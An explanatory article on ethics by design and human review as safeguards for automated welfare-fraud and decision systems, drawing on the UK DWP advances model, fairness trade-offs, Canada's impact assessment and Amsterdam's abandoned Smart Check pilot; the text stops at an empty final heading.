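# Ethics by design and human review as safeguards in automated decision systems

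## What are ethics by design and human review, and which risks are they meant to reduce?

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about individual people. Benefit offices use such systems to pick out doubtful claims, employers to sort job applicants, hospitals to read scans, and police forces to estimate who will reoffend. Many now use a machine-learning model, which is a program that derives its rules from patterns in past cases instead of having a programmer write them. These models are sometimes wrong, and the organisations that use them commonly rely on two safeguards. Ethics by design means turning ethical values, such as fairness or privacy, into requirements for a system and checking them at each stage of its development. Human review means that a person, such as a caseworker, doctor, recruiter or police officer, examines the model's result for a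 case and can change the decision before it takes effect.

### One benefit application, from data to decision

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age on low incomes. New claimants wait some weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance to cover their bills until then. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the financial year 2024/25. It uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud among the requests before paying out. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record of December 2025, describes most of the steps in this process.

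Suppose a woman who has just lost her job asks for an advance. DWP has already trained the model on earlier requests, using the characteristics and outcome of each claim. The benefit's computer system sends her claim data to the model, which returns a probability that her request is fraudulent. This probability is the model output, a term that covers any score, label, ranking, recommendation or text that a model gives for one case.

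To act on a probability, the department also needs a threshold. Claimants who score above it go to DWP staff for review, as the barristers' magazine Counsel explains. DWP's record gives no figure, so this example assumes a threshold of 0.7 and a score of 0.8 for her. Her request is therefore flagged. Payment pauses, according to a diagram in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023), and a DWP employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the advance. If the employee declines it, the claimant can appeal or ask again, and her Universal Credit claim continues separately. The result of the review goes back into the model as new data.

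If the claimant is honest, the flag was a false positive, meaning the model marked a case as fraudulent when it was not. A fraudulent request that scores 0.3 and passes is a false negative. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Raising it to 0.9 would make fewer honest claimants wait but let more fraud through.

DWP's fairness assessment of the same system, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), suggests that a false positive usually causes only a short delay. The median payment to people whom the model flagged and an employee then cleared came one day later than an automatically approved payment. However, the median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and these claimants asked for money early because they need it. It is also unclear how many people are wrongly flagged. DWP reports that the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud as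 a random selection of requests. If two in a hundred random requests were fraudulent (an invented figure), six in a hundred flagged requests would be, and the other ninety-four claimants would have been delayed unnecessarily. For a different DWP programme, which re-examines Universal Credit claims, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab in which only 21 per cent of reviews identified a payment error. DWP is still trialling a model for choosing those cases, so the figure does not measure a model's accuracy, but it gives some idea of how often a check can fall on someone who was paid correctly.

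The flag on the woman's request is effectively a recommendation to look more closely, and the employee decides whether to pay or refuse. DWP makes the same distinction for a newer scheme in which banks check accounts against eligibility rules. It says in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* that a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing". DWP does not mention any use of machine learning in this scheme.

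How much the distinction between automated and human-reviewed decisions matters depends on how the reviewer treats the system's output. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, considers a decision automated in effect if the person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) borrows the word "quasi-automation" for human decisions influenced by a system's recommendation. Deference is the more precise term for accepting the output without independent grounds or against one's own evidence. A reviewer who departs from the output overrides it.

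### Where each safeguard acts

Ethics by design is applied before deployment, while the organisation can still change the system easily or drop it. The broadest question is whether software should score these people at all. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) previously required every Universal Credit claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance, so the realistic choice was between a small burden on everyone and a larger one on a selected few. The organisation also has to examine the data, because past outcomes include any mistakes earlier officials made, and decide which characteristics the model may use and how many false positives are tolerable. Finally, it has to plan the workflow around the model, including what the employee sees, how much time she has, and how a claimant can object. The European Commission has published a method that spreads such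 questions over the stages of development.

DWP does not tell the employee who receives a referral that the model generated it, or show them the risk score. It also mixes in randomly selected control cases, so that receiving a file is weaker evidence against the claimant. Such choices, made before the review begins, determine much of what a reviewer can do.

Human review takes place after deployment, one case at a time. Reviewers can consider facts that designers did not foresee, and in principle they can prevent a wrong refusal. They cannot correct errors in requests that nobody reviews. DWP says the "ultimate safeguard" is that a human always intervenes and makes the decision, yet its own fairness assessment compares flagged requests with those "approved automatically". These statements are consistent only if the first refers to requests that the model sends for review. A fraudulent request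 that the model fails to flag is therefore paid without review, unless another fraud control or the random sample catches it.

### Which risks each can reach

Both safeguards most directly address the risk of wrong decisions. Better data and testing before launch can reduce errors across all cases, but designers plan for types of case, and some claimants fit none of them. In EDPS's example, a welfare system should detect when income records conflict with what a claimant declared, or when no document shows a claimant's hardship, and hand the case to a person. EDPS also warns that systems are often poor at detecting cases they can't handle, so a person may never see them. Even a correct review can come too late. For example, police may release people flagged by a system after a human assessment, but only once they have been arrested and searched.

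Discrimination is harder for a reviewer to detect because it usually shows only in totals, so an employee could handle every file correctly and never notice it. The fairness assessment found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, while employees refused the referred requests of both groups at an equivalent rate. If the same share of referred requests turns out to be legitimate in both groups, the group with more referrals also has more honest people waiting. The result was clearer for older age groups, which had more referrals and a smaller share of correct ones.

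Designers can look for such patterns, within limits. The UK's Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, investigated whether the model disadvantages them. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reported assurances from DWP, partly on the basis of classified information, that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. Referral rates still differed by nationality in 2024/25, as one would expect if other characteristics of a claim correlate with nationality. Leaving an attribute out of a model therefore does not prove that the model treats groups equally.

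The checks also need data that organisations often lack. Too few flagged claimants had answered DWP's optional equality questions, so DWP could test only one characteristic protected by British equality law, age. It judged the concerns about discrimination "minimal" and decided to retrain the model. The campaign group Big Brother Watch calls the same model "riddled with algorithmic bias" in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. Neither judgement can settle whether the model discriminates by race or sex, because DWP had too little data to test for either.

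The totals could also overstate the model's accuracy. DWP counts a referral as correct if the employee refused payment, so if employees refused requests simply because the model flagged them, their mistakes would be counted as correct referrals and used to train the model. DWP makes this less likely by hiding the score from employees and adding control cases. Other organisations show reviewers the score, so the problem is a more serious concern there.

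Another risk is that nobody can explain or contest a decision. Ethics by design can require records, reasons and a route of appeal, and human review provides a person who can give reasons and listen to an objection. In the benefit example, the employee can tell the woman why he refused the advance, but he can't tell her why her request was singled out, because the workflow shields him from the score. DWP also keeps most details of the model secret on the ground that disclosure would help fraudsters.

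The last risk is a system that should not exist, because its purpose is wrong or because it performs too badly to use on anyone. Human review of individual cases can't remove this risk, since a reviewer can reject one output but the system keeps producing others. EDPS argues that having reviewers may even make things worse, because organisations treat them as a safety net that justifies deploying a defective system, and test it less thoroughly. Ethics by design addresses this risk in principle by asking about the system's purpose. But the people who answer that question usually work for the organisation that wants the system, and the procedure can't by itself stop the organisation from building it anyway.

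### Three positions for the human

Human review in the strict sense is only one way to put a person in charge of a machine. An expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines for the European Commission distinguish three such ways, which the law firm Kramer Levin summarises as different degrees of oversight.

- A human in the loop can intervene in every decision, and in the strict form approves each one before it takes effect.
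- A human on the loop monitors the system while it runs and intervenes if something looks wrong.
- A human in command handles no individual cases. This person decides what the system is for and when to use it, sets its rules and checks its overall results.

If the person does nothing, the case waits when they are in the loop, but the machine's decision stands when they are on the loop. A single system can also combine positions. DWP's employee is in the loop for flagged requests, and nobody is in the loop for the rest. The officials who compare referral rates between age groups and order a retraining are in command. They can see the disparity that the employee misses, but they can't help the woman whose payment is on hold this week. An official who watched the referrals arrive and could switch the model off would be on the loop. EU law requires "human oversight" for some systems, and the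 phrase can cover all three positions, so readers learn little from a promise of oversight unless they know which position it refers to.

### Where the two ideas come from

Ethics by design comes largely from value sensitive design, an approach to computing that Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s. Its premise is that technical choices favour some values over others, whether or not anyone intends it. Designers should therefore find out whom a system will affect, including people who never use it, and what is at stake for them. A benefit claimant, for example, lives with the result of a system that an employee uses.

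The study of human review is older, and began with pilots and the operators of industrial plants. By the early 1980s automation had changed their work so much that the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such jobs tend to go wrong. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable tries to remove him, she argued, but leaves him an arbitrary collection of the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator typically still has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

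Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer have the skill to take control, and abnormal situations demand more than average ability. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant, which operators who controlled a process by hand acquired by coming in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Bainbridge added that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would not have.

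Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Citing laboratory work on vigilance, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her deeper objection is that the organisation installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check its decisions. She concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task", because the operator cannot follow the computer's calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for the task to begin with, it is unclear why the operator's opinion should prevail.

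Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to a benefit office. A caseworker doesn't have to stabilise a plant within seconds, and she can review a decision properly if she has evidence the model lacked, such as a payslip or a phone call with the claimant. The argument applies most strongly where the reviewer sees only the data that the model has already processed, and where wrong outputs are so rare that looking for them is like watching a dial that hardly moves. The point about fading skill applies to any office where new staff learn the job by checking a machine's suggestions. Bainbridge also drew a conclusion that is often left out of discussions of safeguards. She wrote that a plant needs a reliable automatic response to failures too fast for any operator, and that if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

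### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

A reviewer can fail through automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other available information, even when the suggestion is wrong. This can lead to an error of commission, in which the person follows a wrong output. For example, a caseworker might refuse an honest claimant because the system marked her as high risk, although the payslip in the file supports her account. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Automation bias is a tendency, whereas deference is what a reviewer does in a given case and can have other causes. A caseworker may doubt an output but still accept it for fear of the consequences of being wrong.

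Reviewers can also show algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person, which leads them to override correct outputs. This is not the exact opposite of automation bias, which concerns how people weigh a machine's suggestion against other evidence rather than against a human adviser's. Both can occur in the same office, even in the same caseworker on different files. The override rate alone therefore cannot prove automation bias or careful review. Either a low or a high rate can be appropriate, depending on how often the model is wrong and whether reviewers overrule it in the right cases.

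## How are ethical requirements built into a decision system?

Ethics by Design for AI is a method for turning a short list of values into tasks for developers to carry out as they build a system. *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021) describes the method for researchers applying for funding from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The European Commission requested the document, but it is not official EU guidance, and applicants may choose another method. However, the Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) instructs readers to use ethics by design for highly innovative activities. None of this binds a benefit office that builds a fraud model with its own budget, though the office could adopt the same method.

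### From six values to 63 tasks

Dainow and Brey start from six values, which draw on the 2019 guidelines by the Commission's expert group.

- Respect for human agency: people make their own decisions and keep their freedom and dignity.
- Privacy and data governance: people have a right to privacy and to the protection of their data.
- Fairness: people have equal rights and opportunities, and nobody gains or loses undeservedly.
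- Individual, social and environmental well-being: the system contributes to all three and harms none.
- Transparency: the people concerned can find out what the system is for, what data it uses and how it works.
- Accountability and oversight: people understand and control the system, and take responsibility for its effects.

Values as general as these give a programmer little to work with. The team therefore derives requirements from each value, which are conditions that the finished system must meet, and then tasks that help to meet them. It fits the tasks into whatever development method it already uses. Finally, it chooses tools, such as a datasheet, which is a standard description of a dataset's origin and contents. The guide has 63 numbered tasks, spread over six phases:

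1. Specification of objectives: deciding what the system is for.
2. Specification of requirements: planning the work and assessing its risks.
3. High-level design: laying out the main parts of the system.
4. Data collection and preparation.
5. Detailed design and development: building a working system.
6. Testing and evaluation.

Teams can repeat or mix phases, and they can skip tasks that are irrelevant to their project. For example, a program that manages appointments needs less transparency than one that approves loans, because the latter must be able to explain each refusal to the applicant.

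### Fairness in a benefit model, phase by phase

Suppose a department wants a model like DWP's for Universal Credit advances. All the figures in this example are invented.

The process starts with the system's objective. Dainow and Brey consider an objective unacceptable if it is likely to cause people financial harm, and a delayed payment harms an honest claimant who needs the money today. The department might therefore narrow the objective so that the model may send a request to an employee but never refuse it, and the employee must decide within a day. The department should also consult people outside the office, such as a welfare adviser, who might warn that claimants over 50 more often have paper records that don't match the online form. If the objective itself conflicts with the values, for instance because the department wants to discourage honest people from claiming, the project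 should not proceed.

In the requirements phase, fairness becomes a number. The department decides to limit how often the model flags honest people:

wrongful flag rate = honest claimants flagged ÷ all honest claimants

Statisticians call this the false positive rate. The department limits it to 5 per cent in every age group and requires the highest group's rate to be at most 1.25 times the lowest.

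It could have chosen a different measure. For example, it could require flags to be equally reliable in every group, meaning that the same share of flagged requests turn out to be fraudulent. This can conflict with equal wrongful flag rates if some groups commit more fraud than others. Let *p* be the share of requests that are fraudulent, *v* the share of flags that are correct, and *c* the share of fraudulent requests that the model catches. Then

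wrongful flag rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

A model might catch 15 per cent of dishonest claimants and be right about 6 per cent of the people it flags. In a group where 2 per cent of claimants are dishonest, it would then flag 4.8 per cent of the honest ones. In a group where 4 per cent are dishonest, it would flag 9.8 per cent. The model would flag honest people in the second group about twice as often, although its flags are equally reliable in both. Dainow and Brey leave the choice of fairness measure to the project, so a team could complete every task on their list and still adopt a definition of fairness that many claimants would reject.

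The high-level design must include a way to measure the rate. The calculation requires data on honest claimants whom the model let through, as well as the results of flagged requests. The system should therefore send a random sample of all requests to staff, who investigate them fully without knowing which ones the model flagged. It also needs a log of every score and decision, a way for employees to override the model, and a separate store of claimants' ages for testing. If the department also wants to test for racial discrimination, it must plan at this stage how to collect the data, which DWP lacked.

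Dainow and Brey advise developers to assume that data are biased or incomplete until they show otherwise. Suppose the training records show fraud in 4 per cent of requests from people over 50, but the random sample shows only 2 per cent. Earlier officials may have refused older claimants on weaker evidence, or the records may come mostly from cases that already looked suspicious. The department would then correct the records or train the model on randomly selected cases, and document what it changed. Preparing the data can also introduce bias. If developers delete every incomplete record, for example, they may remove most of the records for a small group.

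During detailed design, developers treat the limit as a constraint and look for the model that finds the most fraud while keeping the wrongful flag rate at or below 5 per cent in every age group. They could remove inputs that raise the rate for older people without helping to find fraud, or raise the threshold for everyone and accept that more fraud will go undetected. Separate thresholds for each age group would be the most direct solution, but treating people differently by age may be unlawful.

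Dainow and Brey also suggest counterfactual evaluation as a check for bias. In this case, a developer would change only the age on a request and see whether the score changes. An unchanged score doesn't prove that the model is fair, since other entries, such as time at an address, can stand in for age.

The department then tests the model on 10,000 randomly selected requests that staff have fully investigated and that developers did not use for training.

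| Age group | Honest claimants | Honest claimants flagged | Wrongful flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 7,840 | 314 | 4.0% |
| 50 and over | 1,960 | 156 | 8.0% |
| All | 9,800 | 470 | 4.8% |

The model would pass if the limit applied only to claimants as a whole, but it clearly fails for people over 50. The requirement should also state in advance how many people from each group the test must include. If the sample had contained only 100 honest claimants over 50 and the model had flagged 8, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 4 to 15 per cent. A department keen to launch could then argue that nobody had shown a breach.

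Dainow and Brey consider a model that fails an ethical test unfinished, even if it does everything else it should. They want developers to treat the failure as seriously as a bug and keep working until the system passes. This is sensible for a fault that developers can fix, but it sets no limit on attempts. A department could retrain and retest until the model passed by luck, or quietly relax the passing threshold. It would do better to write a stopping rule during the requirements phase, before it has invested much in the model. For example, it could allow two rounds of correction, each with fresh test data, and if the model still failed, end the project and check a random selection of requests instead. Amsterdam abandoned a welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, after a pilot.

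Somebody has to enforce such a rule. Dainow and Brey call for people with clear responsibility for ethics and the authority to enforce their decisions, but let each organisation decide how to arrange this. In a small organisation, a senior developer could do the job part-time, but seems unlikely to stop a project that a minister has already announced.

A later version of the method, the AI4People Institute's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024), defines more clearly when an organisation can reject a system. It places one approval between the preliminary impact assessment and the design work, and another before the system goes live. Senior managers and board members have defined roles in this process. For the benefit model, the organisation would check the objective at the first approval and the results in the table at the second.

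### IEEE 7000 and the choice of values

IEEE 7000 is a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2021, and its approach is known as value-based engineering. It differs from Ethics by Design mainly in where the values come from. Dainow and Brey supply six, whereas a company that follows IEEE 7000 works out with the people affected which values its product touches. Jansen, Henschke and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics by Design and Research Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, describe five processes:

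1. The company explores the context, including whether the project is ethically feasible and whom it affects.
2. It collects the values, harms and benefits that matter to these people, and ranks them.
3. It turns them into "ethical value requirements", which can be technical or organisational.
4. It analyses what could threaten each value and designs features to reduce the risk.
5. Throughout, it keeps a record that lets others trace each feature back to a value.

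Claimants at the benefit office might say that the worst part of a check is not knowing why their money is late. The department could then require a message within an hour that says an employee is checking the request and when to expect a decision. A team working only from a general list might miss this. However, the result depends on whom the company asks, and the company still ranks the answers. Jansen and colleagues mention that the ranking can also "enhance their corporate value proposition", which suggests that a value with no commercial benefit could rank low.

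The AI4People Institute incorporates the international version of the standard, ISO/IEEE 24748-7000, into its own process, so an organisation can use both approaches. It could start with the six values and use consultation to find what they leave out.

### What companies do, and who can block a release

Many organisations buy their decision systems, so the supplier's procedure matters as well. Microsoft rewrote its internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, over the past year. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the new version has core requirements for every AI model, platform service and application, and further requirements for particular scenarios, such as systems that act with some autonomy. A new chapter covers how Microsoft deploys AI, including applications from other companies. Teams must assess, measure and reduce the risks of their product,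 and continue to do so after release.

Some projects need a more thorough examination, which Microsoft calls a Sensitive Use review. A project qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities,
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, or
- restrict or undermine human rights.

A model that helps decide who receives benefits would probably meet the first criterion. Teams submitted more than 450 such cases between July 2025 and June 2026. Nearly 30 per cent were systems built for particular customers, a category that would include a government's fraud model.

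Microsoft says that these reviews provide oversight and guidance. A council led by its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, meets every quarter to oversee the programme. Neither role includes a stated power to veto a product. Microsoft makes a firmer promise about its most advanced models in an entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, where it undertakes to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. But that promise is part of a policy on dangers such as threats to national security, and an ordinary model for sorting benefit claims is unlikely to come under it.

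Microsoft also claims to have declined to build and deploy certain applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. However, the figures for 2025 and 2026 count submissions, and critics who suspect that such programmes are for show would want to know how many submissions ended in a refusal or a substantial change.

IBM calls its programme Ethics by Design. Employees known as focal points assess projects in their part of the business and refer difficult ones to a central AI Ethics Board, whose responsibilities include decisions about products and services. This makes it clearer who can block a release. But the board's members work for IBM, so they are no more independent of the company's interests than Microsoft's reviewers are.

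### What happened when companies helped to write the guidelines

The EU-funded project AIOLIA tried to make ethical principles practical by pairing researchers with organisations that develop or use AI. *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition* (Bayerl, Lawlor and colleagues, 2026) covers six European cases in fields including medicine and security. In each case, the participants defined the principles that mattered for their system, broke them into components and proposed practical measures. Transparency, for example, includes traceability, which an organisation can support by logging what the system does.

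This produced 175 measures, 101 technical and 74 organisational. The largest number addressed bias and fairness. The principles broadly matched those in the Commission's framework, but the participants did not agree on how the principles related to each other. Some treated transparency as a separate principle, and others as part of avoiding bias. Accuracy appeared under human oversight in one place and under the avoidance of harm in another. A team that expects to derive a separate set of tasks from each of the six values will probably find that the same task serves several values, and that a change made for one value affects the others.

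The company partners found it more natural to talk about risks than about ethics. Bayerl and colleagues recommend using the language of risk to establish common ground and give people a reason to address ethics. A benefit office that does this should distinguish risks to the organisation, such as a lawsuit, from risks to the claimant. A wrongful one-day delay may harm the claimant without causing the office any trouble.

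A risk to the organisation, such as a lawsuit, differs from a risk to the claimant. For example, a wrongful one-day delay may harm the claimant without causing the office any trouble.

The participants' professions also influenced what they proposed. In one case, participants observed that data scientists tend to favor technical solutions and lawyers tend to favor governance. Human oversight was the only principle for which the six cases produced technical measures alone. This is a notable gap because a reviewer also needs time, training and permission to disagree, which a developer cannot program. Some measures of this kind appeared under other principles, such as the avoidance of over-reliance. Participants in another case feared that staff would become "passive validators" of the system's decisions, and that employers would later replace experts with people who know too little to notice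 subtle errors.

Bayerl and colleagues recommend that guideline writers involve future users with different levels of expertise, record disagreements, and review the measures when the system or its use changes. For other organisations, they propose a simplified four-step procedure: choose the principles, divide them into components, write measures for each component, and check that the result is complete and correct. The project's 175 measures are better read as candidates than as proven remedies, because they were collected from what participants considered useful and some of the systems were still at an early stage.

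### Canada's questionnaire and the human reviewer

In the methods above, the organisation decides for itself how much human review a system needs. Canada's federal government ties that decision to a score. Under its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it starts using a system. The assessment is a questionnaire about the project, the algorithm, the data, the likely effects of the decisions, and the precautions the department has taken. The department must publish the results.

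The answers produce a percentage score, which places the system at one of four levels. Level I covers scores up to 25 per cent and indicates brief, reversible effects, while level IV covers scores above 75 per cent and indicates irreversible, perpetual ones. Under the directive as revised in 2023, systems at levels I and II may make decisions without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must be able to intervene at specific points in the process, and a human must make the final decision. The department's most senior official must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system.

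Under these rules, a model that only delays an advance by a day might score low enough to need no reviewer, while one that ends a person's benefit should score higher. But if a department earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for precautions, the questionnaire's formula reduces the risk score by 15 per cent. A system at 55 per cent would then drop from level III to level II and no longer require a human decision. This is reasonable if the precautions work as well as a reviewer would. However, the department answers the questions itself, before the system has made any real decisions. If an official underestimates how long a wrongful refusal affects someone, the score may be too low to require a reviewer who could have corrected the refusal.

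## Does ethics by design make the resulting system fairer?

Following a single system from its design to its use on real people can show whether ethics by design made it fairer. Amsterdam allowed this for Smart Check, a welfare-fraud model it abandoned in 2023. The city gave the model's code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and sent back the totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports calls this one of the first in-depth looks at a system built under ethical guidelines.

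### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can send it to investigators. They may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home unannounced. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) cites a city official who said that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. An undetected mistake can also hurt the applicant, who may have to repay the money later. The city aimed to keep vulnerable people out of debt rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025).

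The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first check. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find serious errors in a larger share of those cases. In one document it projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a largely separate contribution from each input, so that staff could see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

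The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, including any mistakes staff had made in them. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. The cases were also unusual in that staff had labelled more than half of them investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

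According to the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, it assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights, and planned training and written instructions to stop employees from trusting the output too much. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who advised the city on welfare, first heard about Smart Check in late 2021. Its criticism led the team to use fewer inputs and to remove age. But in March 2022 the council called for the whole experiment to stop, arguing that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's data through an algorithm was disproportionate. The city went ahead with the experiment. The team could address the complaint about age by deleting an input,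 but it could not resolve the complaint about proportionality that way, since even a perfectly unbiased model would have to process the data of the other 97 per cent.

### Which kind of fairness?

A model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Lighthouse Reports compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures, with these results for the first version of Smart Check:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
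|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongful flag rate (share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of the four measures. The exception was the second measure, by which it treated Dutch applicants worse because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake.

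The city chose the third measure because officials wanted the burden of being investigated without cause to fall on each group in proportion to its size. They rejected the second measure because they thought it was mainly about the model's efficiency.

This choice is reasonable, but it is weaker than it sounds. The figures in the table imply that staff had judged 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants in this data and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 per cent of each group, it would have met the city's definition. But it would have flagged 26 per cent of the innocent Dutch applicants and 34 per cent of the innocent non-Dutch ones, so an innocent non-Dutch applicant could still complain of unequal treatment.

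### Why a model cannot satisfy every measure

In the earlier example of a benefit model, flags were equally reliable in two groups, but honest people were flagged about twice as often in the group with more fraud. In a second example, two groups of 1,000 people each apply for a benefit. Serious errors appear in 100 applications from group A and 200 from group B. In group A, a model flags 45 of the applications with errors and 45 correct ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is therefore 50 per cent. Its wrongful flag rate is 45 out of 900 correct applications, or 5 per cent. The table shows three ways the model could treat group B.

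| | Group A | Group B, equal precision | Group B, equal wrongful flag rate | Group B, both equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Errors found | 45 | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| Correct applications flagged | 45 | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% | 69% | 50% |
| Wrongful flag rate | 5% | 11% | 5% | 5% |
| Share of errors found | 45% | 45% | 45% | 20% |

If the wrongful flag rates are equal, a flag is much stronger evidence against someone in group B than against someone in group A. An investigator who knew this would have reason to treat the two groups differently.

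In the last column, both measures are equal, but only because the model finds 20 per cent of errors in group B and 45 per cent in group A. It would have to miss errors in group B that it would catch in group A. A perfect model would avoid this problem because it would find every error and flag nobody without one.

Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed when the groups' true error rates differ. This is slightly too strong for precision and the wrongful flag rate, which conflict only if the model must also find the same share of errors in each group, as the last column shows. That is a natural requirement, so an organisation usually has to decide which inequality it will accept. More careful programming can reduce errors, but the organisation still has to make this decision.

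### The first test, the repair and the pilot

In May 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications. Staff then rechecked the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

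The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. They were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. Without this comparison, officials might have assumed that the model had copied the caseworkers' prejudices, or that the existing process was neutral.

To repair the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whom staff had found worth investigating, and more weight to those whose applications were in order. For Western applicants it did the reverse. Errors then seemed less common among non-Western applicants in the training data, so the model was less likely to learn to give high scores to people like them.

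By the city's chosen measure, this worked. The model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap between how reliable its flags were for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap grew too. The city did not notice because it had not checked whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model can treat migrants fairly as a whole and still discriminate against migrant women.

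The live pilot in mid-2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model did badly on both of the city's criteria. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved investigation. The bias also reversed, with women now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

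More than half of the cases the model was trained on were worth investigating, so its threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants. This could explain the excess of flags, and raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the people who applied in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants.

The city's own account is more favourable. According to a project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found fewer false positives and apparently better performance than the old method, but could not determine whether the model discriminated. The claim about false positives is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' finding, since more investigations with about the same success rate would produce more false positives. Lighthouse Reports' version deserves more weight because the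 organisation has published its data and code, whereas the summary gives no figures. But that data came from the city, which could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers assessed the same applications during the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, a human reviewed each one alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could not compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any comparison with caseworkers depends on data from an earlier period.

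The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile because a pilot of this size may be too small to settle the question. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it included 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, it would have wrongly flagged about 22 per cent more women than men, but chance could easily produce that gap. If it wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, the percentage gap would be about the same, but chance would be an unlikely explanation. A percentage gap alone therefore cannot establish that a model is biased.

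In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot," and Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Success or failure?

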